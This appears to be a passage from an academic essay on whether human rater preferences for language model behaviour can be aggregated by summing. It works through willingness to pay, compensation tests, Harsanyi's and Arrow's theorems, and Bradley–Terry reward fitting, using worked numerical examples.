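Ines has \$1,000 and the utility function above, with $k=1$. This is an extreme value, chosen to make the effect easy to see. She would pay up to \$632 for D. If D were already in place, the least she would accept to give it up is the amount $a$ that solves $\ln(m+a)=\ln(m)+k$, so

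$$a=m\,(e^{k}-1)$$

which is \$1,718. Jonas has plenty of money and quasi-linear utility, and C is worth \$1,000 more to him than D.

| Policy in place | The other side would pay at most | The person who prefers it would accept at least | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | \$632 (Ines) | \$1,000 (Jonas) | C stays |
| D | \$1,000 (Jonas) | \$1,718 (Ines) | D stays |

Whichever policy is adopted first stays in place, and each is Pareto efficient once adopted. If Jonas first gave Ines \$600 for some unrelated reason, she would have \$1,600 and would pay up to \$1,011 for D. D would then replace C, although nobody's preferences had changed.

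Here bargaining leads to whichever policy the starting rights favour, whereas with quasi-linear utility it led to D no matter who had the right to choose. *Consumer Surplus, the Coase Theorem* (Lozada, 2020) gives the same dependence as a reason to call the Coase theorem false, since the set of efficient allocations generally shifts with the distribution of income.

Compensation tests don't resolve this either. Just, Schmitz and Zerbe (2012), in *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis*, distinguish two versions of the Kaldor–Hicks test. A change passes Kaldor's version if the winners could compensate the losers afterward. It passes Hicks's version if the losers could not have paid the winners enough to give up the change. The moves from C to D and from D to C both fail Kaldor's version and both pass Hicks's. Hammitt (2015), in *Implications of the WTP–WTA Disparity for Benefit–Cost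 Analysis*, observes that such conflicts are more likely when people would demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it.

### How a change and its reversal can both pass

Kaldor's version can also approve both moves, as in Scitovsky's example with the loaves and bottles. Under some conditions we can say exactly when this happens. Let $p_i$ be what person $i$ would pay for a change, and $a_i$ what they would accept to forgo it, with both amounts negative for people who lose. The change passes if $\sum_i p_i>0$, and the reverse change passes if $\sum_i a_i<0$. If both are true, then

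$$\sum_i (p_i-a_i)>0$$

so at least one person would pay more to get the change than they would accept to give it up. Just and colleagues prove this for cases where the possibilities for production stay fixed. They show that it requires an inferior good, meaning one that people want less of as they get richer, and they think such cases are rare in practical policy.

A model's behaviour may itself change how much a dollar matters to a rater. Suppose Lena can't afford a doctor and relies on the plain medical answers that policy D gives. An extra dollar is worth two thirds as much to her under D as under C, because under D she doesn't need to save for a consultation. If she would accept no less than \$40 to give up D, she would pay up to \$60 to get it. Suppose another rater, with quasi-linear utility, loses \$50 under D. Starting from C, Lena could pay the other rater \$50 and still gain. Starting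 from D, the other rater could pay Lena \$40 and still gain. Both moves pass the test, so it doesn't tell the developer which policy to adopt. Transferable utility rules out such cases.

Boadway's problem arises with ordinary goods when prices change. Suppose Adam and Eve share 100 loaves of bread and 100 bottles of wine. Adam always spends three quarters of his budget on bread and the rest on wine, and Eve does the opposite. Each allocation in the table below is efficient, and the last column gives the market price that supports it.

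| Allocation | Adam | Eve | Price of a loaf, in bottles |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 loaves, 10 bottles | 50 loaves, 90 bottles | 0.60 |
| Second | 90 loaves, 50 bottles | 10 loaves, 50 bottles | 1.67 |

Moving from the first allocation to the second takes goods from Eve and gives them to Adam. He can't compensate her and still gain, because the first allocation was efficient. But at the new prices, he could give up goods worth about 114 bottles and be as well off as before, while Eve would need only about 88 to make up her loss. The sum of these compensating variations, with Eve's counted as negative, is +26. For the move back, at the old prices, Eve's gain is worth about 68 bottles and Adam's loss about 53, so the sum is +15. By this test, both moves are improvements, even though neither creates anything.

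The mistake is to assume that Adam and Eve could make these payments at fixed prices. Real payments would change what each of them bought, and therefore prices. Johansson and Kriström (2022), in *The Boadway Paradox Revisited*, propose calculating the amounts in an equilibrium that includes the compensation. The amounts for a pure redistribution then sum to zero, as they should.

Blackorby and Donaldson (1990), in *The Case against the Use of the Sum of Compensating Variations*, argue that ruling out all such contradictions requires households to have almost identical preferences of a special form, which real households don't have. However, according to the entry in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, money gains add up consistently if relative prices stay the same. A developer's decision about how much a model should hedge is unlikely to change relative prices, so Boadway's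 problem is probably minor for most choices about model behaviour. It could matter for a policy that changed what people pay for legal or medical advice.

### Are the stakes small enough to ignore wealth effects?

One defence of money measures is that wealth effects hardly matter when little is at stake. *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation* (2024) shows that, for small price changes, the same approximate formula gives both what people would pay and what they would accept. The two amounts are also close under log utility. A rater with \$1,000 and $k=0.01$ would pay \$9.95 for D and accept \$10.05 to give it up. The starting policy would matter only if the other side's stake fell between those amounts.

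Small stakes make the test more consistent but no fairer, because the rater with \$100,000 still offers 100 times as much as the one with \$1,000, however small $k$ becomes.

Most single responses involve small stakes, but the developer chooses a policy that will produce many of them. Suppose each of 10,000 responses adds 0.0001 to the utility of a rater with \$1,000. She would pay about ten cents for any one of them. Those amounts add up to almost \$1,000, but she would pay only \$632 for the whole set, which adds 1 to her utility. Whitfill and Slocum's method adds up values prompt by prompt. When the values are in money, this is correct only if paying for one improvement doesn't change what a rater would pay for the next.

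People also depart from the theory when stakes are small. *Value and Outcome Uncertainty as Explanations for the WTA vs WTP Disparity* reports laboratory experiments with coffee mugs, chocolate bars and lottery tickets in which people demanded two to four times as much to give up an item as they would pay to get it. In field surveys about hunting permits, people demanded four to five times as much. Wealth effects of the size above can't explain gaps this large.

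Suppose the \$10, \$6 and \$3 are what Ana, Ben and Chloe would each pay for the policy they prefer, and each would want twice as much to give it up. If C is already in place, Ben and Chloe want \$18 to give it up, and Ana offers \$10. If D is already in place, Ana wants \$20, and the other two offer \$9. Whichever policy is in place stays, so the wording of the labelling question could decide which one has the larger total. Hammitt recommends that when some people gain and others lose, we ask directly whether the benefits justify the harms, instead of debating which valuation to use.

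### Weighting each rater's dollars

The developer could answer Hammitt's question by giving poorer raters' dollars more weight. If we accept that equal values of $k$ are equal gains, each rater's weight should be proportional to $1/m$, the utility of an extra dollar. The \$9.95 and the \$995 then count equally, since each is 0.995% of the rater's wealth.

Dividing by standard deviation is a rough way to weight raters. It produces the right weights only if everyone cares equally about the responses. Proper weights require information about each rater's wealth, which ordinary preference records don't contain. They also require an ethical judgment about how much a dollar matters to each person, which the theorem about transfers made unnecessary.

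Weights are less reliable when stakes are large. For Ines, $1/m$ is 0.001. Multiplying this by her willingness to pay gives 0.632, and multiplying it by the amount she would accept gives 1.718, though her gain in utility is 1. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) likewise finds that, with wealth effects, weights on the average amount are hard to interpret except for small changes. It also considers the median, which depends much less on the exact weights. But like the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, the median does not reflect the size of Ana's stake.

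### Measuring everyone from one reference point

Money-metric utility is another way to avoid the inconsistencies. Bosmans, Decancq and Ooghe (2018), in *Who's afraid of aggregating money metrics?*, define it as the least income a person would need, at fixed reference prices, to be as well off as they are now. Each person has one number for each outcome, so a change and its reversal can't both raise the total.

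For model behaviour, we can use a reference policy instead of reference prices. If the reference is C, Ines would need \$2,718 under C to be as well off as she is with D and \$1,000, so moving from C to D raises her money-metric utility by \$1,718. If the reference is D, she would need only \$368 under D to be as well off as she is with C and \$1,000, so the same move raises it by \$632.

| Reference policy | Ines's gain from D | Jonas's loss | Total |
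|---|---|---|---|
| C | +1,718 | −1,000 | +718 |
| D | +632 | −1,000 | −368 |

Each reference gives a consistent ranking, but the two rankings are opposite, and Ines and Jonas's preferences can't show which reference is right. Chambers and Hayashi (2008), in *Money metric utilitarianism*, describe a similar difficulty with prices, where high reference prices for luxury goods give the wealthy more weight. They also prove that adding up money metrics, possibly averaged over several sets of prices, is the only method that satisfies a short list of conditions. The most important condition is that the ranking use only aggregate data about the economy and so ignore how goods are distributed. This suits a statistician who has no data about individuals, but a developer with labels from individual raters doesn't need the restriction.

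A developer who uses money metrics also doesn't have to simply add them up. Blackorby and Donaldson objected in 1988 that rules based on money metrics may reject a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one, because the poorer person's money-metric utility can rise by less than the richer person's falls. Bosmans and colleagues reply that some of these transfers allocate goods inefficiently, and that a good rule only has to approve transfers that don't reduce efficiency. They show that a rule can do this while giving priority to people with low money-metric utility. Such a rule still has to treat two people with the same money-metric utility as equally well off, which is a value judgment.

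### Harms that people refuse to price

Money measures are least reliable for the most serious harms. Nobody can pay more than they have, so a poor rater's willingness to pay stops rising once the stakes are high enough. Suppose a policy would harm someone with \$1,000, lowering her utility by 10. She would pay \$999.95 to prevent it. The rater with \$100,000 would pay \$995 for a gain of 0.01, so in dollars the two look almost equal. But the poorer rater would need about \$22 million in compensation to accept the harm, and by that measure her stake could outweigh those of thousands of other raters.

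Some people would not accept certain policies for any amount of money. One rater might refuse any payment for a model that mocks his religion, while another might refuse any payment for a model that won't criticise religion. The theorem about transfers doesn't apply to these raters, because it assumes that some amount of money makes up for the difference between any two policies. If we record a refusal as an infinite loss, one rater can block a policy that benefits millions of people, and two opposite refusals leave the total undefined. If the labelling form requires a number, these raters have to invent one, and we can't tell a rater who enters zero in protest from one who doesn't care.

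The dollar amount also measures the rater's own loss from a bad answer, not the loss to someone who relies on it. A rater who only reads a dangerous medical answer might pay \$5 to replace it, but a patient who might follow the advice has more to lose.

A developer could leave such harms out of the total by first ruling out certain behaviour, then comparing money values among the remaining policies. This doesn't work for the two raters who disagree about religion if every available policy goes against one rater's refusal. The developer then can't honour both refusals, and neither rater has named a price that could settle the matter.

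## Can a sum be justified without transfers?

Choices between gambles show how much a person cares about one outcome compared with another, and they don't involve money. A rater who would accept no payment for a model that mocks his religion might still prefer a small risk of such a model to the certainty of one that gives dangerous medical advice. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) uses such choices to argue for adding up utilities even when transfers are impossible.

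### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem concerns lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. A policy is a lottery over responses. Harsanyi's first premise is that each person's preferences over lotteries obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so the person maximises expected utility. The most important axiom is independence. If Ben prefers lottery $p$ to lottery $q$, independence requires that he also prefer $p$ mixed with a third lottery to $q$ mixed with that lottery in the same proportion.

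The second premise is that society's ranking, which in our example is the developer's, obeys the same axioms. The third is that this ranking respects unanimity. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the developer, and if somebody prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the developer prefers the first.

Let $U_i(p)$ be person $i$'s expected utility from lottery $p$, and let $W(p)$ be the developer's. The theorem is that there are positive weights $w_i$ and a constant $b$ such that

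$$W(p)=\sum_i w_i\,U_i(p)+b$$

The proof has three steps. First, if two lotteries give everyone the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent between them, so the developer must be too. $W$ therefore depends only on the individual utilities, and we can write it as $F(U_1,\dots,U_n)$.

Second, when we mix two lotteries, expected utilities mix in the same proportions. This is true of each person's utility and of the developer's, so for any two lists $u$ and $v$ that lotteries can produce,

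$$F(\lambda u+(1-\lambda)v)=\lambda F(u)+(1-\lambda)F(v)$$

Third, the lists that lotteries can produce form a convex set, and the only functions with this property on such a set are weighted sums plus a constant. The second half of the unanimity premise then lets us choose positive weights.

Harsanyi's weights are the same for every decision, whereas the weights for each efficient policy in the supporting-hyperplane argument could change from one decision to the next. Suppose each rater's utility adds up across topics, and the developer lets Ben lose 6 and Chloe lose 3 on medical questions so that Ana can gain 10. If the same gains and losses are possible on legal questions, the developer must make the same choice there, even though Ben and Chloe have already lost once.

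If the only options are the direct policy D, the cautious policy C and mixtures of the two, the theorem implies almost nothing. Ana and Ben disagree about every pair of these options, so unanimity never applies.

### A sum, but whose weights?

Suppose the developer uses weights of 1 for all three raters, so that D wins by 1 point. Doubling Ben's scale doesn't change his preferences, so we can write the same ranking as

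$$W=U_{\text{Ana}}+U_{\text{Ben}}+U_{\text{Chloe}}=U_{\text{Ana}}+\tfrac12\,(2U_{\text{Ben}})+U_{\text{Chloe}}$$

Ben's weight is now ½. A second developer might start with the doubled scale and give everyone a weight of 1, and then C wins by 5. Both developers satisfy every premise, and both can say they weight the raters equally. The theorem gives a reason to use some weighted sum, but "equal weights" means nothing until someone chooses the scales.

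Harsanyi's separate argument for equal weights supposes that you choose a policy without knowing which of the three people you will be, with an equal chance of being each. You would then maximise the average of their utilities. But to calculate that average, you have to decide how being Ana under the direct policy compares with being Ben under the cautious one. Two impartial people could make that comparison differently and choose different policies.

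Other ways of setting the weights bring in considerations that the theorem leaves out. We could standardise each person's scale, for example by its range. We could also imagine the raters bargaining, and pick the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over what they would get without an agreement. This rule doesn't need a common unit, but it can reward threats. Suppose two people are dividing a dollar, and one can destroy \$20 of the other's money if they fail to agree. The victim gains \$20 just from reaching an agreement, and the product is largest when the person making the threat takes the whole dollar.

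Even when nobody makes threats, a weighted sum can't make an even split of the dollar the single best outcome if both people's utility rises in a straight line with money. The even split can have the largest sum only if a cent adds the same amount to the sum whoever gets it, and then giving everything to one person has the same sum. A developer who strictly prefers the even split to both extremes can't satisfy Harsanyi's premises, because each person has the same expected utility from the even split as from a coin flip between the extremes.

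Peter Diamond made a related objection in 1967. If Ana's stake were 9 instead of 10, C and D would tie under equal weights, and so would every mixture of them. Some people would think a coin flip fairer, because it gives each side a chance. They would have to reject the second premise, since under independence a mixture of two tied options can't be better than either one.

### Does the theorem support utilitarianism?

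Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics but described Harsanyi's result as "primarily a representation theorem". Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities describe how people choose between gambles, and Sen saw no reason to assume that they also measure how well people's lives go, which is what utilitarians want to add up.

We can see the difference by supposing that welfare has its own scale, on which three outcomes are worth 0, ¼ and 1 to both Ana and Ben. Each dislikes risk enough to be indifferent between the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the other two. Their von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are then 0, ½ and 1, the square roots of their welfare.

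| | Ana's welfare | Ben's welfare | Total welfare | Total von Neumann–Morgenstern utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | ¼ | ¼ | ½ | 1 |
| Second policy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A classical utilitarian prefers the second policy, but an observer who adds up the von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities is indifferent, because the square roots give extra priority to people who are badly off.

John Weymark added in 1991 that we don't have to use these utilities. The axioms concern only what people prefer, so we could describe the same preferences with the welfare numbers instead. The observer's ranking wouldn't change, but we would write it as a sum of square roots. Whether the formula is a plain sum therefore depends on which numbers we use.

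Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, reply by starting with a classical utilitarian who ranks certain outcomes by total welfare, $\sum_i w^*_i$. They assume that this person can extend the ranking to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's premises. By Harsanyi's theorem, a weighted sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, $\sum_i b_i u_i$, then represents the same ranking. Each $u_i$ is some increasing function $f_i$ of that person's welfare, since both numbers put certain outcomes in the same order. The two sums also have to agree on every comparison, so for some increasing function $f$,

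$$f\Big(\sum_i w^*_i\Big)=\sum_i b_i\,f_i(w^*_i)$$

Under mild conditions, this equation holds only if all the functions are straight lines. Each person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is then the same as their welfare, apart from the zero point and unit. So anyone who accepts Harsanyi's premises must maximise a weighted sum of welfare.

The square-root example fails this test. Welfare levels of ¼ and ¼ have the same total as ½ and 0, but their square roots add up to 1 in the first case and about 0.71 in the second. A classical utilitarian could not extend their ranking to lotteries for these two people without breaking one of the premises. For instance, both people would prefer a welfare of 0.3 for certain to an even chance of 0 or 1. The gamble gives each of them an expected welfare of 0.5, so a utilitarian who maximises expected total welfare would choose it and overrule their unanimous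 preference.

Given this reply, Sen's side must either accept that gambles measure welfare or say that a utilitarian should sometimes reject one of the premises. The second position is not absurd, since someone who thinks that people are too cautious for their own good might want to overrule them. Fleurbaey and Mongin describe their argument as an answer to Sen, not a proof of utilitarianism, and acknowledge that objections to the premises remain. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) accepts that a different reply, by John Broome and Mathias Risse, identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he doesn't find that reply sufficient as an ethical argument.

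Fleurbaey and Mongin's main result requires that people's utilities can vary independently. This is easy to satisfy with private goods, because we can throw away one person's share without affecting anyone else. But a model's users all share a single policy, and when everyone shares the same goods, the condition fails if any two people have the same utility function. Among millions of users, many will. A more general version of the result relaxes the condition, but the weights may then no longer be unique, and some sets of weights that represent the ranking include negative ones.

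### Why different beliefs break the theorem

The proof treats the probabilities in a lottery as facts that everyone accepts. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that Harsanyi's theorem requires people to have common beliefs.

Suppose the developer currently flips a fair coin to choose between D and C. A proposal would instead choose D if a bill becomes law and C otherwise. Ana thinks the bill has an 80% chance of passing, while Ben and Chloe think it has a 20% chance. None of them cares about the bill itself. The table shows what each expects to gain compared with C.

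| | Coin flip | Policy depends on the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | +5 | +8 |
| Ben | −3 | −1.2 |
| Chloe | −1.5 | −0.6 |

All three prefer the proposal. The developer must assign the bill a single probability $q$. With equal weights, D is worth 1 more than C in total, so the coin flip is worth ½ and the proposal is worth $q$. The sum therefore matches the raters' unanimous preference only if $q$ is greater than ½.

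Suppose the same proposal comes up for legal questions, where Ana's stake is 8 and the others' stakes are the same. All three again prefer it to a coin flip. But D now has a total of −1, so the proposal is worth $-q$ and the coin flip −½. The developer must therefore believe that $q$ is less than ½, and can't satisfy both requirements.

Different weights could fix this pair of decisions. But as long as all the weights are positive, we can construct another conflicting pair, because D's weighted total is positive when Ana's stake is large enough and negative when it is small enough. The developer could avoid the problem altogether only by ignoring Ana, or by ignoring both Ben and Chloe.

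The raters agree on the proposal only because each side expects to win. At least one side's probability is wrong, so their agreement is a poor reason to accept the proposal. A developer could choose to respect unanimity only when people also agree about the facts, but Harsanyi's argument would then support summing preferences only for those choices.

### Which comparisons does a rule use?

Economists also describe what a sum assumes by asking how far we can change people's utility scales before a rule changes its ranking. If two sets of numbers contain the same meaningful information, a rule should give the same ranking for both.

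| What we can compare between people | Changes that must leave the ranking the same |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $u_i\to a_iu_i+b_i$, with a different positive $a_i$ and a different $b_i$ for each person |
| Units | $u_i\to a\,u_i+b_i$, with the same positive $a$ for everyone |
| Units and levels | $u_i\to a\,u_i+b$, with the same $a$ and $b$ for everyone |

All three rows assume cardinal utility. The second row is unit comparability. If levels are also comparable, we can say which of two people is better off.

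Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have utilities of 5, 20 and 12 under the cautious policy, and 15, 14 and 9 under the direct one, so the stakes are still +10, −6 and −3. We can compare the sum with maximin, which picks the policy under which the worst-off person does best.

| Change to the scales | Sum under C and D | Lowest utility under C and D |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37, 38 | 5, 9 |
| Add 20 to Ana's | 57, 58 | 12, 9 |
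| Double Ben's | 57, 52 | 5, 9 |
| Divide Ben's by four | 22, 27.5 | 5, 3.5 |
| Double everyone's, then add 20 | 134, 136 | 30, 38 |

Adding 20 to Ana's scale doesn't change the sum's choice of D, but doubling Ben's scale does, so the sum requires a common unit but not comparable levels. Maximin does require comparable levels, because adding 20 to Ana's scale switches its choice from D to C by making Ana no longer appear to be the worst-off person. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure everyone's welfare relative to a coin flip, which gives maximin a common zero point, but applying maximin to those numbers treats everyone as equally well off under the coin flip.

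### Another route to the sum

In 1977, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers gave another argument for equal weights that uses unit comparability but doesn't involve lotteries. Suppose that a ranking respects unanimity and doesn't change when we swap two people's utilities, shift people's scales separately, or multiply all the scales by the same number. The ranking must then go by the plain sum.

To check this for the three raters, we can set each person's zero at the policy they like less, since separate shifts don't matter. D is then (10, 0, 0) and C is (0, 6, 3). We first compare D with (0, 6, 4), a slightly better version of C with the same total as D.

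Names don't matter, so we can put each list in ascending order, which gives (0, 0, 10) and (0, 4, 6). Subtracting 6 from the third person's utility in both lists gives (0, 0, 4) and (0, 4, 0). These contain the same numbers in a different order, so they rank equally, which means D and the improved version of C must also rank equally. The improved version is better than C for Chloe and no worse for anyone else, so D must rank above C. The same procedure works for any two lists with equal totals.

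d’Aspremont and Mongin, in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem*, show how this argument is related to Harsanyi's. When society ranks lists of utilities, the independence axiom is equivalent to unit comparability. Mixing two lists with a third one multiplies them both by the same number and then shifts each person's utility by a separate amount. Independence requires that this leave the ranking unchanged, which is what unit comparability requires as well. Without the condition about names, but with a continuity condition, the weights may differ between people, which is also what Harsanyi's theorem allows.

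The condition about names determines how to combine the numbers once we have them, but not whether to enter Ben's loss as 6 or 12. Shifting the scales separately isn't ethically neutral either. If we know that Ben is much worse off than Ana, a rule ignores this only because somebody has decided that levels shouldn't count.

### What happens if nothing is comparable?

If we can't compare people's utilities at all, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem applies. Suppose there are at least three options and we want a method that turns any set of individual preferences into a complete, consistent ranking. If everyone prefers one option to another, the method should rank it higher. Its ranking of two options should depend only on people's preferences between those two. There should also be no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always decide the ranking. Arrow proved that no method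 satisfies all these conditions.

Arrow's method uses only the order of each person's preferences. Sen showed in 1970 that using cardinal utilities instead doesn't avoid Arrow's theorem if each person's scale can still change separately. Suppose Ben has utilities of 14 and 20 for two options. By choosing a new zero point and unit, we can turn these numbers into 0 and 1, or 0 and 1,000. A rule that looks only at these two options, and has to treat all such rescalings alike, can use only the fact that Ben prefers the second, so Arrow's theorem still applies.

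Majority voting can produce preferences that no reward model can reproduce. Suppose a third policy, R, refuses to answer sensitive questions. Ana prefers even a refusal to hedging, so she ranks the policies D, R, C. Ben ranks them C, D, R, and Chloe ranks them R, C, D. Two of the three raters prefer C to D, two prefer D to R, and two prefer R to C. A reward model would have to score C above D, D above R, and R above C, which is impossible.

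This can happen in pooled training data too. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, divide a reward model's excess error into a part caused by the limits of the features it uses to describe responses and a part caused by comparisons that no single score can rank consistently. Richer features reduce the first part but increase the second, because they let the model distinguish responses on which the pooled preferences conflict. A larger reward model therefore doesn't remove the difficulty.

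The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* contrasts two readings of Arrow's theorem. William Riker thought it showed that a certain populist idea of democracy was impossible, while Sen thought it showed that social decisions need more information than people's orderings provide. The sum uses one kind of extra information, unit comparability. Normalisation rules avoid the impossibility differently, by making the weight of a person's preference between two options depend on the other options.

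### How AI researchers use the theorem

In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) propose a way to train reward models that aims to recover the ordering given by the population's average utility. They justify this target by citing Harsanyi, whose axioms they describe as widely accepted. They get equal weights because their summary of his theorem includes a requirement that society treat users symmetrically.

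However, their utilities are not quite Harsanyi's because, as they note, they define utility over guaranteed outcomes instead of lotteries. They infer it from how randomly people choose between two responses, and they get a common unit by assuming that the random part of the choice has the same spread for everyone. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't provide a common unit, and it supports adding up these numbers only if they also describe how people would choose between gambles. In the square-root example, an observer who added up the wrong numbers reached a different decision.

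Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to preference aggregation on practical, political and foundational grounds. Their practical objection applies even if one accepts Harsanyi's sum as an ideal. They think the theorem is most naturally about welfare preferences, which concern only what is good for the person who holds them. Developers often collect other kinds of preferences. If a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories, most may say yes. Adding up their answers might measure users' immediate enjoyment but would leave out copyright holders' legal and moral claims.

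Mixing the two kinds of preference can also count some interests twice. Suppose only 7 of Ana's 10 points concern her own use of the model, and the other 3 reflect her view that plain answers are good for other people. If Ben's and Chloe's stakes are entirely personal, counting only what each rater wants for themselves changes the total for D from +1 to −2.

For judgments about harm, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that developers might select the annotators most affected by it, or even give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. A utilitarian could accept such a rule if those people knew more about the harm, so the method for combining labels need not have the same form as the ethical goal.

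The political objection is that no developer with a realistic chance of building an AI system that impartially serves all of humanity would have an incentive to build it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that such a system would concentrate a lot of power and would have to solve the planning problems that make centrally run economies inefficient. These arguments are weaker against a reward model for one company's assistant, which scores responses and doesn't plan an economy. The incentive problem remains, since a company has reason to care more about paying customers than about other people its model affects.

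Their foundational objection is the closest to Sen's. People may have no settled preference between some options, and comparing one person's gains with another's requires an ethical argument that utility theory can't provide. They don't claim that such comparisons are always impossible. If refusing to wear a mask would spare one person some inconvenience but make another severely ill, the illness should clearly count for more. This supports rough comparisons between people when the difference is large, but it doesn't help much with Ana's 10 against a combined 9.

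Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with standards suited to its role, negotiated by the people it affects. They expect people to agree on standards more easily than on a single scale for everybody's preferences. But "answer medical questions plainly" is a standard, and Ana and Ben disagree about it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a better answer for systems that have little effect on anyone but the user, which is to let each party have its own. If Ana gets the direct policy while Ben and Chloe keep the cautious one, Ana gains 10 compared with C and nobody loses, so the developer doesn't need to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. This doesn't work when one person's model can harm others.

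### Which premises hold for raters?

The first premise, that people maximise expected utility, is doubtful for raters, and ordinary labels can't be used to test it because they don't involve gambles. There is also evidence that some raters don't judge consistently, which is a more basic problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds that the most consistent annotators give significantly higher harm ratings than the least consistent ones. Compared with using everyone, using only the consistent annotators changes the majority label on 17 prompts, and using only the inconsistent ones changes it on 11. The errors therefore don't simply cancel out, and a sum that gives unstable judgments as much influence as stable ones makes the result more permissive.

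Whether the second premise holds is largely the developer's choice. Maximising expected reward satisfies it, but the usual training objective also includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. If two responses have equal rewards and equal reference probabilities, always giving the same one incurs a penalty of $\tau\log 2$, while an even mixture incurs none. The objective therefore ranks the mixture above both responses, although independence requires all three to tie. This violation matters little if the penalty is only there to guard against errors in the reward model, because the penalty is then not part of the developer's view of what is good for people.

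Unanimity is attractive when raters agree about the facts, but disputes about model behaviour often involve facts. Ben may prefer cautious medical answers because he thinks plain answers often lead people to hurt themselves, while Ana thinks this is rare. Raters may also differ in their beliefs about the model. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) analyses labellers who judge an action partly by what they believe the agent will do next. In a simplified setting, it proves that mistaken beliefs lower the trained policy's expected return by at most the largest disagreement between labeller and agent, divided by $1-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the weight on each future step relative to the one before. With $\gamma=0.99$, that limit is 100 times the largest disagreement, so the guarantee is weak for tasks with many steps.

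A developer could reduce these problems by establishing the facts separately, then asking raters to choose between gambles with stated probabilities. The answers would put each rater's stakes on a separate cardinal scale, but the developer would still have to decide whether a 6 for Ben means twice as much is at stake as a 3 for Chloe.

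## Do comparisons show how strongly each rater cares?

Ordinary preference data contain choices between responses, not between gambles. Suppose every label carries its rater's ID, each rater judges thousands of pairs, and the developer fits a separate reward function to each rater. In the Bradley–Terry model, a rater chooses the higher-reward response more consistently when the difference in reward is larger, so the fitted rewards seem to measure strength of preference.

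### What a separate fit recovers

Let $u_i(x)$ be rater $i$'s utility from response $x$, and let $\beta_i$ be the rater's consistency. Someone with a $\beta_i$ near zero chooses almost at random, and someone with a large $\beta_i$ nearly always picks the response they prefer:

$$P_i(x\succ y)=\sigma\big(\beta_i\,[u_i(x)-u_i(y)]\big)$$

If we multiply all of a rater's utilities by $k$ and divide $\beta_i$ by $k$, every probability stays the same. The labels therefore determine only the product of consistency and utility difference, no matter how many the developer collects.

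Hana and Ivo disagree about responses X and Y:

| | Preference | Consistency | Picks the preferred response | Fitted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | X by 1 | 3 | 95% of the time | 3 in favour of X |
| Ivo | Y by 2 | 1 | 88% of the time | 2 in favour of Y |

Each fit has the right direction, but the fits sum to favour X by 1, while the utilities sum to favour Y by 1. If Hana instead preferred X by 3 and had a consistency of 1, she would produce the same labels, and X would have the larger total utility. The developer therefore cannot tell from the labels which of the two cases is real.

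Researchers usually remove this ambiguity by convention. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the ordinary formula sets the consistency factor to 1, and that estimating the factor requires a "calibration reward function", meaning cases where the reward is already known. For matters of taste, the developer would have to know in advance how strongly Hana feels about something. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), standard methods treat the factor as one fixed number that represents how noisy human feedback is overall.

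*The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which is about personalising models, gives each user a set of weights on several rewards and requires the weights to sum to one. Fitted values of 6 and 2 then become weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and so do fitted values of 3 and 1. This works for personalisation, because doubling all of one user's weights doesn't change which response suits that user best. But if users' rewards were summed, the same requirement would give every user the same total weight, even if some cared more than others.

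*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) can compare workers' reliability because it assumes they all share one reward function. Its scale runs from 1 for a perfect annotator, through 0 for someone who labels at random, to −1 for an "adversarial" worker. If most workers preferred X, Ivo's honest choices would give him a negative score.

### Could choice noise be the common unit?

The fitted values do have a unit of a kind. Suppose a rater adds a random error to the utility of each response and picks the higher total. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the choices follow the formula above with $\beta_i=1/s_i$, where $s_i$ is the spread of the errors. Each fitted difference is then

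$$\frac{u_i(x)-u_i(y)}{s_i}$$

which measures the preference in multiples of the rater's own noise. Adding these numbers amounts to adding utilities only if $s_i$ is the same for everyone. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) spells out this assumption when it derives the model from annotators' biases, which it takes to have "the same scale parameter". Aouad and colleagues rely on a similar assumption to get their common unit.

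The assumption holds only if an error of a given size represents the same amount of welfare for Hana as for Ivo. But people's errors also depend on how carefully they read, how well they know the subject and how tired they are. If a good night's sleep raised Ivo's consistency from 1 to 2, his fitted value would double to 4 and Y would beat X by 4 to 3, even though neither person's utilities had changed.

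A developer could instead adopt noise as the unit on ethical grounds, by deciding that the smallest difference each person can reliably detect counts equally. That would give more weight to people who make fine distinctions. A professional editor might perceive many steps between two drafts where a casual user perceives one, but the answer may matter more to the user.

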